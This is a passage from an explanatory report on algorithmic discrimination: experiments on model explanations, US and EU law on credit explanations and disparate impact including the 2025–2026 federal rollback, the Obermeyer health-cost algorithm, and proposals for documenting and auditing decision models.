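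Suppose participants override the recommendation "teacher" for 20 women, of whom ten are professors and ten are teachers. They correct ten mistakes and make ten new ones, so the total stays the same, but the gap narrows because fewer female professors are taken for teachers. In the experiment, participants who saw gendered words also wrongly classed more male professors as teachers, which narrowed the gap further.

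Overriding a model's rejections of women could be worthwhile even if overall accuracy stays the same, because it helps women whom an employer looking for professors, for example, would otherwise have missed. But the benefit depends on the model being biased in the direction people expect. Language models favoured women in many recent hiring tests, so a recruiter who assumed the opposite and overrode their rejections of women could widen that gap.

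The work-related highlights are a more immediate problem because they made the model look reasonable, and participants then followed its stereotyped recommendations more closely, which widened the gaps. An inspector who looks only for suspicious words would find this kind of explanation reassuring.

### What other experiments add

Other research mostly supports the finding that explanations do little to help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that earlier experiments generally failed to confirm that explanations help. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people worse at telling them apart, including one from 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors. There are exceptions, such as a study in which explanations greatly improved people's accuracy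 at detecting deception.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that people may do better with explanations only because they trust the model more, which helps when the model is usually right. This makes some apparent successes hard to interpret. Clearer explanations are also not reliably more useful. In the 2025 test of hate-speech detectors, auditors judged bias poorly with the explanations they found easiest to interpret.

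The evidence comes from a narrow range of people and settings. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covered 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and 11 concerned criminal justice. The experiments by Dodge, Goyal, Schoeffer and their colleagues all recruited members of the public online, who had minutes to learn the task. These experiments do not show how well specialists judge models in their own field. A loan officer may know more about which facts matter for repayment, and a doctor would probably notice the asthma problem at once.

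## What do current laws require to be disclosed, and what do they forbid?

Rejected applicants often depend on the law to get an explanation. Laws that require explanations usually entitle one person to information about one decision, while laws against discrimination may also protect groups from the effects of a neutral rule. An applicant can therefore receive every explanation the law requires and still have no evidence of a disparate impact. Such evidence is also losing some of its legal value in the United States, because federal agencies abandoned disparate-impact claims in 2025 and 2026.

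### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders that turn down an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Lenders normally have 30 days to do this, and they cannot answer only that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

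The commentary allows a lender with a scorecard to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who barely passed. Comparing the applicant with all applicants is the same calculation as a feature attribution for a linear model. If a lender used the call centre's scorecard, the notice to the applicant with 57 points would list the gap in employment (10.5 points below average), experience (6 points) and distance from the office (5 points).

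The lender does not have to explain which way a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. On the credit scorecard that Winnie Taylor described, points first fell and then rose with length of residence, so an applicant could not tell from those words whether staying at the same address would help.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on complex models in 2022 and 2023. It told lenders to give accurate and specific reasons even if their model is hard to explain, and not to pick an item from a standard list if it isn't the real reason. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects. Lenders must still give accurate and specific reasons whether or not the guidance on models still applies, because neither the Act nor Regulation B exempts complex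 models. A lender that copies a language model's written reasons into its notices risks violating that requirement, since those reasons can omit the fact that changed the decision.

Even accurate notices do not show a pattern across a group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 | 450 |
| Refused, with "gap in employment" as the first reason | 60 | 225 |

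The gap is the first reason given to a fifth of the refused men and half of the refused women. A refused woman sees only her own notice, which looks the same as a refused man's. To find the pattern, someone would need all the notices and the sex of every applicant.

Lenders often don't know applicants' race or sex, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking. Home loans are an exception, since another law requires many lenders to report both, along with their reasons for refusals. Congress also ordered the collection of data on small-business loans, but in May 2026 the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from what those lenders must report, according to its summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

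### Explanations under European law

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

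The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell customers how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

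Such an explanation can include more information than an American credit notice. The applicant with 57 points might learn that the employment gap lowered the score by 15 points and that 72 would have been enough for an interview. If the firm used sex as an input, the explanation could also reveal that. But the right covers a person's own data, so it does not extend to the selection rates of men and women.

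The right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the same court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person and is based on a system that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

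Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the chapter that defines high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, without mentioning Article 86. Such a delay could mean that the right begins before any system legally counts as high-risk, and organisations could argue that nobody can use it yet.

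The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. This requirement is closer to a search for group patterns, but it gives applicants no right to the results, and it is among the requirements the Commission proposed to delay.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include such liability. According to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, it also required the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but a president can largely decide which cases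 federal agencies bring.

In August 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation deleted disparate impact from its examiners' manual, and it now looks only for disparate treatment (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025). In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The largest change for lenders came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B through its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation had recognised an "effects test" since 1977, but it now states that the Act does not provide for one. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

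The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces the Act against some lenders, followed on 7 August 2026. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, it announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind, though it will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in credit. The statement does not bind the public or override state law.

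### How the credit rule treats proxies

Under the old commentary, a lender could break the law by using a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The commentary's example was a minimum income requirement, which might exclude women and minority applicants at higher rates, but which the lender could probably keep if income was related to creditworthiness.

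The new commentary lets a lender use neutral criteria unless they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender chose or applied them to favour or harm people in particular groups. Intent is therefore part of the test, although a model can use a proxy without anyone intending it.

| What the lender does | Old Regulation B | Amended Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
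| Trains a model whose inputs together reveal race, without intending it | Open to challenge if the results are unequal | Allowed |
| Learns that an input burdens women and keeps it because it predicts default | Must justify the input | Probably allowed |

The last row is less certain because courts would have to decide what the lender intended. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators knew the preference would hurt women, but the Court required proof that they adopted it because of that effect and not merely in spite of it. A lender could likewise argue that it kept an input because it was useful, despite its effect.

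Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own lending. The bureau declined because it considered the question too detailed for a regulation. Others wanted it to state that a statistical imbalance alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts.

### Whether the credit statute covers disparate impact

The CFPB reads the credit statute as banning only intentional discrimination, because it forbids discriminating against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics without referring to effects. By contrast, Title VII, the employment statute, forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. *Griggs* hardly analysed Title VII's wording, but the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision treated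 such references to effects as central.

Opponents of the rule have several replies:

- A Senate report of 1976 stated that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and pointed to *Griggs*.
- The Act tells courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are not.
- One section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgages and similar transactions, also lacks any reference to effects, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact.

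The bureau answers that a committee report cannot override the text, and that the wording on damages may refer to degrees of intent. It has more difficulty explaining the housing section. It argues that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would serve no purpose unless that section covered neutral practices, and that the credit statute has no such exemption. This distinguishes the two laws, but in making the argument the bureau concedes that a ban on discrimination can cover effects without mentioning them.

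Courts have not settled whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of the statute's text, and two have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies that test lending models for bias sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to block the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

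Consumer Finance Monitor expects that the first case will reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well accept the CFPB's reading. Courts do not have to defer to the CFPB on what the statute means. But lenders can rely on the CFPB's rule for now, because the statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

### What remains in force

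| Area | Can people still bring disparate-impact claims? |
|---|---|
| Employment | Yes. Congress wrote the standard into Title VII in 1991 |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes. The Supreme Court recognised these claims in 2015 |
| Other credit, such as credit cards and car loans | Not under Regulation B. The courts have yet to rule on the statute |
| Organisations with federal funding | Not under the main federal statute on race, since a Supreme Court decision of 2001 |
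| State law | In some states |

The housing department has also pulled back from disparate impact enforcement, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. Private claimants in housing and employment therefore have to do more of the enforcement work they used to share with federal agencies.

In employment, the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion went beyond the hiring guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The opinion, as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), would impose liability only when unequal effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It also presumes that selection practices are related to the job. Manatt's *DOJ* quotes the opinion's conclusion that "only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness"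 can create liability.

This would make the second step of the three-step test very easy for employers. Duke Power's diploma requirement might pass, because a vice president thought it would improve the workforce. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. It does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

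The guidelines stayed in the federal code after the opinion (Mondaq), but the EEOC has sent their withdrawal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The agency planned to complete the withdrawal in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027, although National Law Review had seen no final rule when it reported the plan. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July, a change with limited effect on private employers (NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). Courts could still use the four-fifths rule as a rough measure, since the statute requires proof of a disparity but does not specify how to calculate it.

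The EEOC also voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on one neutral criterion, the use of criminal records to screen job applicants, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring if it has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California employment rules from October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested an automated tool for bias. In 2026 California's legislators also passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). In September fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing federal and state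 civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

### Arguments for and against disparate-impact liability

Supporters of the disparate-impact doctrine argue that intent is often impossible to prove, especially when software set the weights. They add that the doctrine gives companies a reason to look for unnecessary barriers, and that a company with a good justification can keep its rule. Commenters on the credit rule said disparate-impact claims are particularly important for automated lending models, car loans arranged through dealers, mortgages and small-business loans.

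The FTC strongly opposes disparate-impact doctrine, mainly because it expects companies afraid of being sued to take race into account to equalize results across racial groups. Justice Antonin Scalia called this "a racial thumb on the scales" in 2009 and thought it might violate the Constitution. Commenters who opposed the credit rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this.

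The strength of this objection depends on how a company responds to a disparity. If the call centre lowered its cut-off for women, it would be treating applicants differently by sex. If it instead deleted the line about employment gaps for everyone, it would score all applicants by the same rule, regardless of sex, though critics could still object that it changed the rule because of the effect on women.

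Another objection is that nearly every requirement disadvantages some group more than others. The legal scholar Gail Heriot has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She says she has never had to pay. If every requirement is suspect, officials can choose whom to pursue for political reasons.

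American law does not treat every disparity as unlawful, and Heriot's offer is a good argument against doing so. The argument has more force if companies can't rely on the justification defence. Alison Somin, whom the FTC also cites, argues that many employers behave as though that defence were worthless. Clearer standards for justification would address that problem without abolishing disparate-impact claims.

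The FTC also objects to estimating people's race from surnames and addresses, citing criticism of the method's high error rates for minorities. These errors are a serious weakness, but they can also hide a disparity, so they are a reason to collect better data.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law has no general requirement of intent, so a case of indirect discrimination turns on the rule's effect and its justification.

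In the 2015 case *CHEZ* (C-83/14), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but held that even a practice unrelated to ethnic origin would be unjustified if its burden on the residents was disproportionate to its aim.

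Under European law, secrecy can also shift the burden of proof to the employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid men about 7% more than women on average under a system of supplements that employees could not understand. The Court of Justice held that once a woman shows such a gap across a fairly large number of employees, an employer with an opaque pay system must prove that the system does not discriminate.

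This gives an employer a reason to explain its rules, but someone must first obtain the averages. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant in Germany asked whether the employer had hired someone else and on what grounds. The court held that she had no right to this information, though a national court could count a refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. So an EU applicant may have a right to know how an automated system handled her own data but no right to find out how other applicants fared.

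EU directives prohibit racial discrimination in employment, education, housing and other services, but they prohibit discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation mainly in employment. A lending model that disadvantages disabled people may therefore fall outside the directives, although national laws often provide broader protection.

### What a neutral rule reveals about intent

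The wording of a neutral rule rarely helps a claimant who has to prove intent. The call centre's line about employment gaps reads the same whether a manager added it to keep women out or because past employees without gaps stayed longer. Evidence of intent would be in emails, meeting notes and discarded drafts. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a decision's effect, the events that led to it and any departure from normal procedure.

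There may be no human decision behind a particular weight in a trained model, but investigators can still ask why the company chose its target variable and inputs, and what it did when tests showed a disparity. In the Dutch student-grant case, Algorithm Audit found a large disparity but no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced. The students would probably have had a much weaker case under a law that required intent.

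The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that outcome data can still support a claim of intentional discrimination. A very large disparity that the company cannot explain may suggest a hidden motive, but a moderate one, such as the call centre's impact ratio of 0.70, would prove little about motive.

Companies therefore have less reason to measure their results. The two bias-testing firms in the first lawsuit expect to lose business, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Regulation B never directly ordered banks to test their algorithms for accidental bias, so the article overstates the change by reporting that they will no longer have a legal obligation to do so. The risk of liability encouraged testing, and that risk remains for mortgages and under some state laws. But for other loans, a lender that tests now takes a new kind of risk,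 because a claimant could use the results to argue that the lender knew about a disparity and wanted it.

The government is also collecting less data of its own. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have reported how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC called the reports unnecessary and burdensome, and in December 2026 it voted to end them (Associated Press, 2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*). The reports counted employees rather than applicants, so they could not show the effect of a screening tool, but they could help identify companies to examine.

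New York City is one of the few places that require employers to publish outcomes. Its law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and post the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

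## What justifies a decision model, beyond showing how it works?

To justify a decision model, an organisation has to argue that it is acceptable to use the model to make decisions about people. An employer can publish its selection rates, and a lender can give accurate reasons for a refusal, without making that argument. The argument can draw on an explanation of the rules and on measured results, but it also needs reasons for what the model predicts, how staff use it and why the organisation chose it over the alternatives.

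### Two lenders with one model

Suppose two lenders buy the same model, and it gives an applicant a 5% chance of defaulting on a one-year loan of $1,000. Both lenders pay 4% for their own money and recover $400 from a borrower who defaults. To break even, they need to charge an interest rate *r* of about 7.4%:

0.95 × $1,000 × (1 + *r*) + 0.05 × $400 = $1,040

One lender charges 9%. The other uses the model to look for low-risk borrowers in neighbourhoods that banks avoid, and charges them 25% because they have nowhere else to borrow. The second lender expects to make about $168 on each loan, and the first expects about $16.

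Now suppose someone asks the expensive lender three questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the rule? | The lender publishes the model's inputs and weights and its own price list |
| Why is this the rule? | The inputs predicted default in past loans, and people in these neighbourhoods accept high rates |
| Is it acceptable to decide by this rule? | Neither of the other answers settles this |

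Selbst and Barocas describe a similar lender and call the practice clearly predatory, because the interest is meant to take as much as possible from vulnerable customers rather than to cover risk. They add that people can judge this without looking at the credit model. According to the sociologist Jacob Faber, whom they cite, lenders treated people of colour this way in the subprime crisis. A defender might reply that an expensive loan is better than none, but that disagreement is about lending policy, and reading the model's weights would not help either side.

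### A health model that predicted cost

In the loan example the model is sound and the lender misuses it. A model can also be accurate at predicting the wrong thing.

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

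The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the program, and asked doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

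The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which the developer used as a stand-in for medical need. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

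Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias with this condition:

average *Y* among white patients with score *R* = average *Y* among Black patients with score *R*

The condition roughly holds if *Y* is cost and fails if *Y* is illness. The results differ because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year on average for the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so other barriers must explain the difference. The researchers suggest transport, inflexible jobs, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to doctors, accepted more preventive care if the doctor was Black.

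To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share by less, because the simulation used the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital could not know in advance.

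### Would reading the model have revealed the fault?

A doctor who read the list of inputs would have found little to object to, since diagnoses and medications bear on a person's health. The weights would also have looked reasonable, because they were suitable for predicting cost. A feature attribution would have correctly shown how each input affected the predicted cost.

A reader could have suspected a problem from the target variable, which takes one line to state, together with at least two decades of research documenting lower spending on Black patients. But showing how large the problem was required the medical records.

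The developer had reasons for predicting cost. Insurers record it accurately, the programs are partly meant to save money, and other companies, hospitals and government agencies use it too. But the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. Illness is also an imperfect target, because hospitals want to know who would benefit most from the program and only assume that these are the patients who need the most care.

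To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without race, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
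| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified high-cost and sick patients fairly well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

Review by doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each score band but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

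The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they changed the target to an index of predicted health and cost, but kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### Valid as a whole, puzzling in its parts

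The health model had sensible inputs and a bad target. A model can also predict something that matters using only inputs that seem unrelated to it.

Suppose the call centre finds 25 odd facts in its records, such as whether someone applied on a weekday. Each fact is true of 55% of the employees who stay for a year and 45% of those who leave. If half of all employees stay, predicting from any one fact would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. But if the facts are independent within each group, predicting that employees with at least 13 of them will stay and the rest will leave is right about 69% of the time.

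Such a model can still have the "manifest relationship" to the job that American law requires if the target variable clearly matters for the job and the model is statistically valid, meaning that it predicts the target.

People who accept this as a justification point out that the employer wants to know who will stay and can test how well the model predicts that. If the employer had to drop every input nobody could explain, the model would lose accuracy and might not treat anyone more fairly. Selbst and Barocas warn that banning puzzling models with a disparate impact could even preserve a disparity, if the company falls back on a method with a larger one.

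Others think statistical validity is not enough. A claimant could argue that 25 odd facts are a poor, indirect measure of some sensible trait, such as reliability, which the employer should measure directly. Validity tests also use past records, and no statistic can show how a model will treat people unlike any in those records. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that people are fairly good at reading a rule and imagining where it might go wrong, but cannot do this with a model they do not understand. In the pneumonia study, for example, a complex model had performed very well in tests, and the researchers found the mistake about asthma only when they read a simpler, less accurate model trained on the same data. They could not tell what other dangerous patterns the complex model had learned.

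An employer should at least have to show that its model is valid, since there is no reason to use a model that predicts nothing useful. But validity cannot justify the choice of what to predict. The health model was valid for predicting cost, and that did not make cost the right target. Asking whether each input makes sense is a good way to look for mistakes, but it works less well as a condition for using a model, because it would reject the 25 odd facts and approve every input to the health model.

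### What an evaluator needs to know

If neither the inputs nor a validity test is enough, an evaluator has to look at the choices people made when they built the model. Selbst and Barocas list what this requires, at a minimum:

1. The values and constraints behind the project.
2. How those values and constraints shaped the model.
3. How the organisation uses the model's output in its decisions.

They illustrate the list with credit scoring. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook. It also faces constraints. Data cost money, few people understand both lending and machine learning, and competitors limit what it can charge. Before credit scores, banks worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A lender that went back to this would probably have to charge everyone more and might lose its customers to competitors.

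These aims and limits affect the model. A lender that wants profit may predict the profit from each applicant, while one that wants to avoid losses predicts default. A lender that wants to reach overlooked borrowers may pay for unusual data about them. Traditional credit scorers have tended not to buy such data, so their models predict less accurately for people on the margins of society. An explanation of the finished model would not include the data the company decided not to buy.

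Two lenders can also use the same prediction differently. One might automatically reject anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The other, a credit union that knows its members, might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%.

A model's use can change long after its developers have finished, and a score that justifies offering someone help may not justify locking them up. Chicago's police had a list of the 400 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in violence. The city sought funding for the project by promising these people more social services but, according to Selbst and Barocas, only put them under surveillance. COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case, began as a way to identify prisoners who would need help after release, and courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial.

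### The case for written records

Much of this information exists only in the memories of the people who built the model, unless someone makes them write it down. Selbst and Barocas therefore propose that organisations document their choices and give outsiders access to the documents.

Developers could document their choices in a public impact statement, modelled on the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970. They would describe the target variable, the data and the inputs they considered, as well as the options they rejected, including doing nothing. They would also predict the effects of each option. The public could comment on a draft. Alternatively, the documents could stay private until a lawsuit, an audit or a similar event triggers disclosure.

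Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default, but nobody can say why, and journalists discover that the model disadvantages Black applicants. Some of the applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. The engineer can only answer that "the data says so". If the law accepted only inputs that make intuitive sense, the lender would lose at this point.

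With records, the engineer could explain why the team used the social media data. The team might have tested the model with and without the data and found that including it reduced the racial disparity. Or it might have found more sensible inputs that worked equally well but were extremely difficult or costly to collect. Selbst and Barocas consider the first reason worthwhile and the second harder to assess, and they think a court should at least hear both. Their example assumes that claimants can bring disparate-impact cases under the credit statute, which is now in doubt, but the same evidence could matter in a case about mortgages or hiring.

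Records also help the people suing. If the team tested a fairer model and rejected it, the claimants could learn this from the documents and would not have to find an alternative themselves. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will still be hard to judge, because neither intuition nor the documents will show whether they are acceptable.

### The comparison with government rulemaking

Strandburg reaches a similar conclusion by comparing decision models with regulations. Before issuing a regulation, an American agency normally publishes a draft with its data and reasoning and considers public comments. It then publishes the final version with a reply to the main criticisms and its reasons for not choosing other options. Even judges who know little about the subject can check this record to see whether the agency ignored something important or reasoned inconsistently.

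Strandburg argues that the law requires officials to give reasons because human minds are black boxes. This is a reply to a common defence of complex models, that people are opaque too. Having to write reasons down makes officials notice gaps in their own thinking and gives other people something to criticise, even though nobody expects the reasons to reveal what went on in an official's head.

Most of what goes into a decision model can be explained in the same way. Strandburg would have an agency publish some of it as part of the rule and keep the rest in a supporting record:

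| Part of the rule | Supporting record |
|---|---|
| What the model is supposed to assess | Where the training data came from and whom they cover |
| Which measurable outcome stands in for it | How the developers tested the model |
| Which inputs it uses | The results of those tests |
| How officials should combine the score with other information | Which learning method and settings the developers chose |

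A campaign group could assess much of a decision model even if the calculation that leads from the inputs to the score remains impossible to explain. In Strandburg's example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a serious crime before trial, but the available data record arrests for any crime. A group that read the published rule would see that it used arrests in place of serious crimes, and could object that arrests also reflect whom the police choose to stop. The group could also have seen the substitution of cost for illness in a published rule.

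### When documents become a formality

One objection is that organisations will fill in the forms and carry on as before. The admissions program at St George's stayed in use despite a committee's review, and DUO's student-grant profile stayed in use despite being public for a decade.

Strandburg's own account contains more reasons for doubt. Many agencies have no data scientists, so they buy models from companies whose contracts restrict what the agency may learn or publish. Staff who don't know how a model was built cannot give real reasons for it. Public comment also has a mixed record. Strandburg cites a study of three proposed regulations in which individual members of the public sent between 72% and 99% of the comments, but for two of the regulations these were almost all form letters. Well-funded groups use the comment process more effectively.

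A company can also write its reasons for using a model after choosing it. It might test twenty models, choose the most profitable one and record only the comparisons that favour it. Records that developers keep as they work are harder to fake, especially if they include every model the team tested.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a completed document as a justification, but a weaker reason not to require documents, because they can still help someone with the power to act years later. DUO's points table, for example, helped investigators trace part of the disparity once they had outcome data. Strandburg says agencies should refuse to accept secrecy about test results and the sources of training data, large agencies should consider hiring a data scientist, and smaller ones could share one.

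### What else was available

A good record would include the other models the organisation could have used, because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to the call centre, and half of each group would stay for a year. The company has two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 750 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |
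| Group A selected | 300 (50%) | 270 (45%) |
| Group B selected | 120 (30%) | 160 (40%) |
| **Impact ratio** | **0.60** | **0.89** |

A company that had only model 1 could argue that accurate predictions require the disparity. That argument fails if model 2 is available at a similar cost. Model 1 is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from reading it whether the argument holds.

In an American employment case, the claimant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This is difficult if the employer uses a large AI system, because the claimant may not have the computers, data or skill to build an alternative model. The employer may also refuse to share its model or data, claiming they are trade secrets.

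Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to show that an alternative exists without building it. Imagine plotting all the models that the employer could have trained, with the gap between groups on one axis and the prediction error on the other. The frontier is the lowest possible error for each size of gap. If the employer's model is on the frontier, a smaller gap would make its predictions worse. If it is some distance away, another model *g* would be better than the employer's model *f* in this sense:

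error(*g*) ≤ error(*f*) and gap(*g*) < gap(*f*) − δ

Here the gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, and δ is the improvement that the claimant wants to demonstrate.

### Estimating the frontier from small models

Finding the frontier directly would mean training many models as large as the employer's. Cen and colleagues instead use a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. The claimant would follow these steps:

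1. Train a set of small models on a sample of the data. Each one minimises error + λ × gap, with a different value of λ, so some models are under more pressure than others to treat the groups equally.
2. Plot the results and draw the lower edge, which is the frontier for small models.
3. Fit the formula below to that edge, then put in the size of the employer's model and of its training data.

lowest error at gap Δ = *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*^*a* + *C*₂/*D*^*b* + *h*(Δ)

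*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of training examples. The function *h* is a curve with three constants of its own. Because *h* does not depend on *N* or *D*, a larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape. The formula has seven unknown constants, so seven small models could in principle be enough to fit it.

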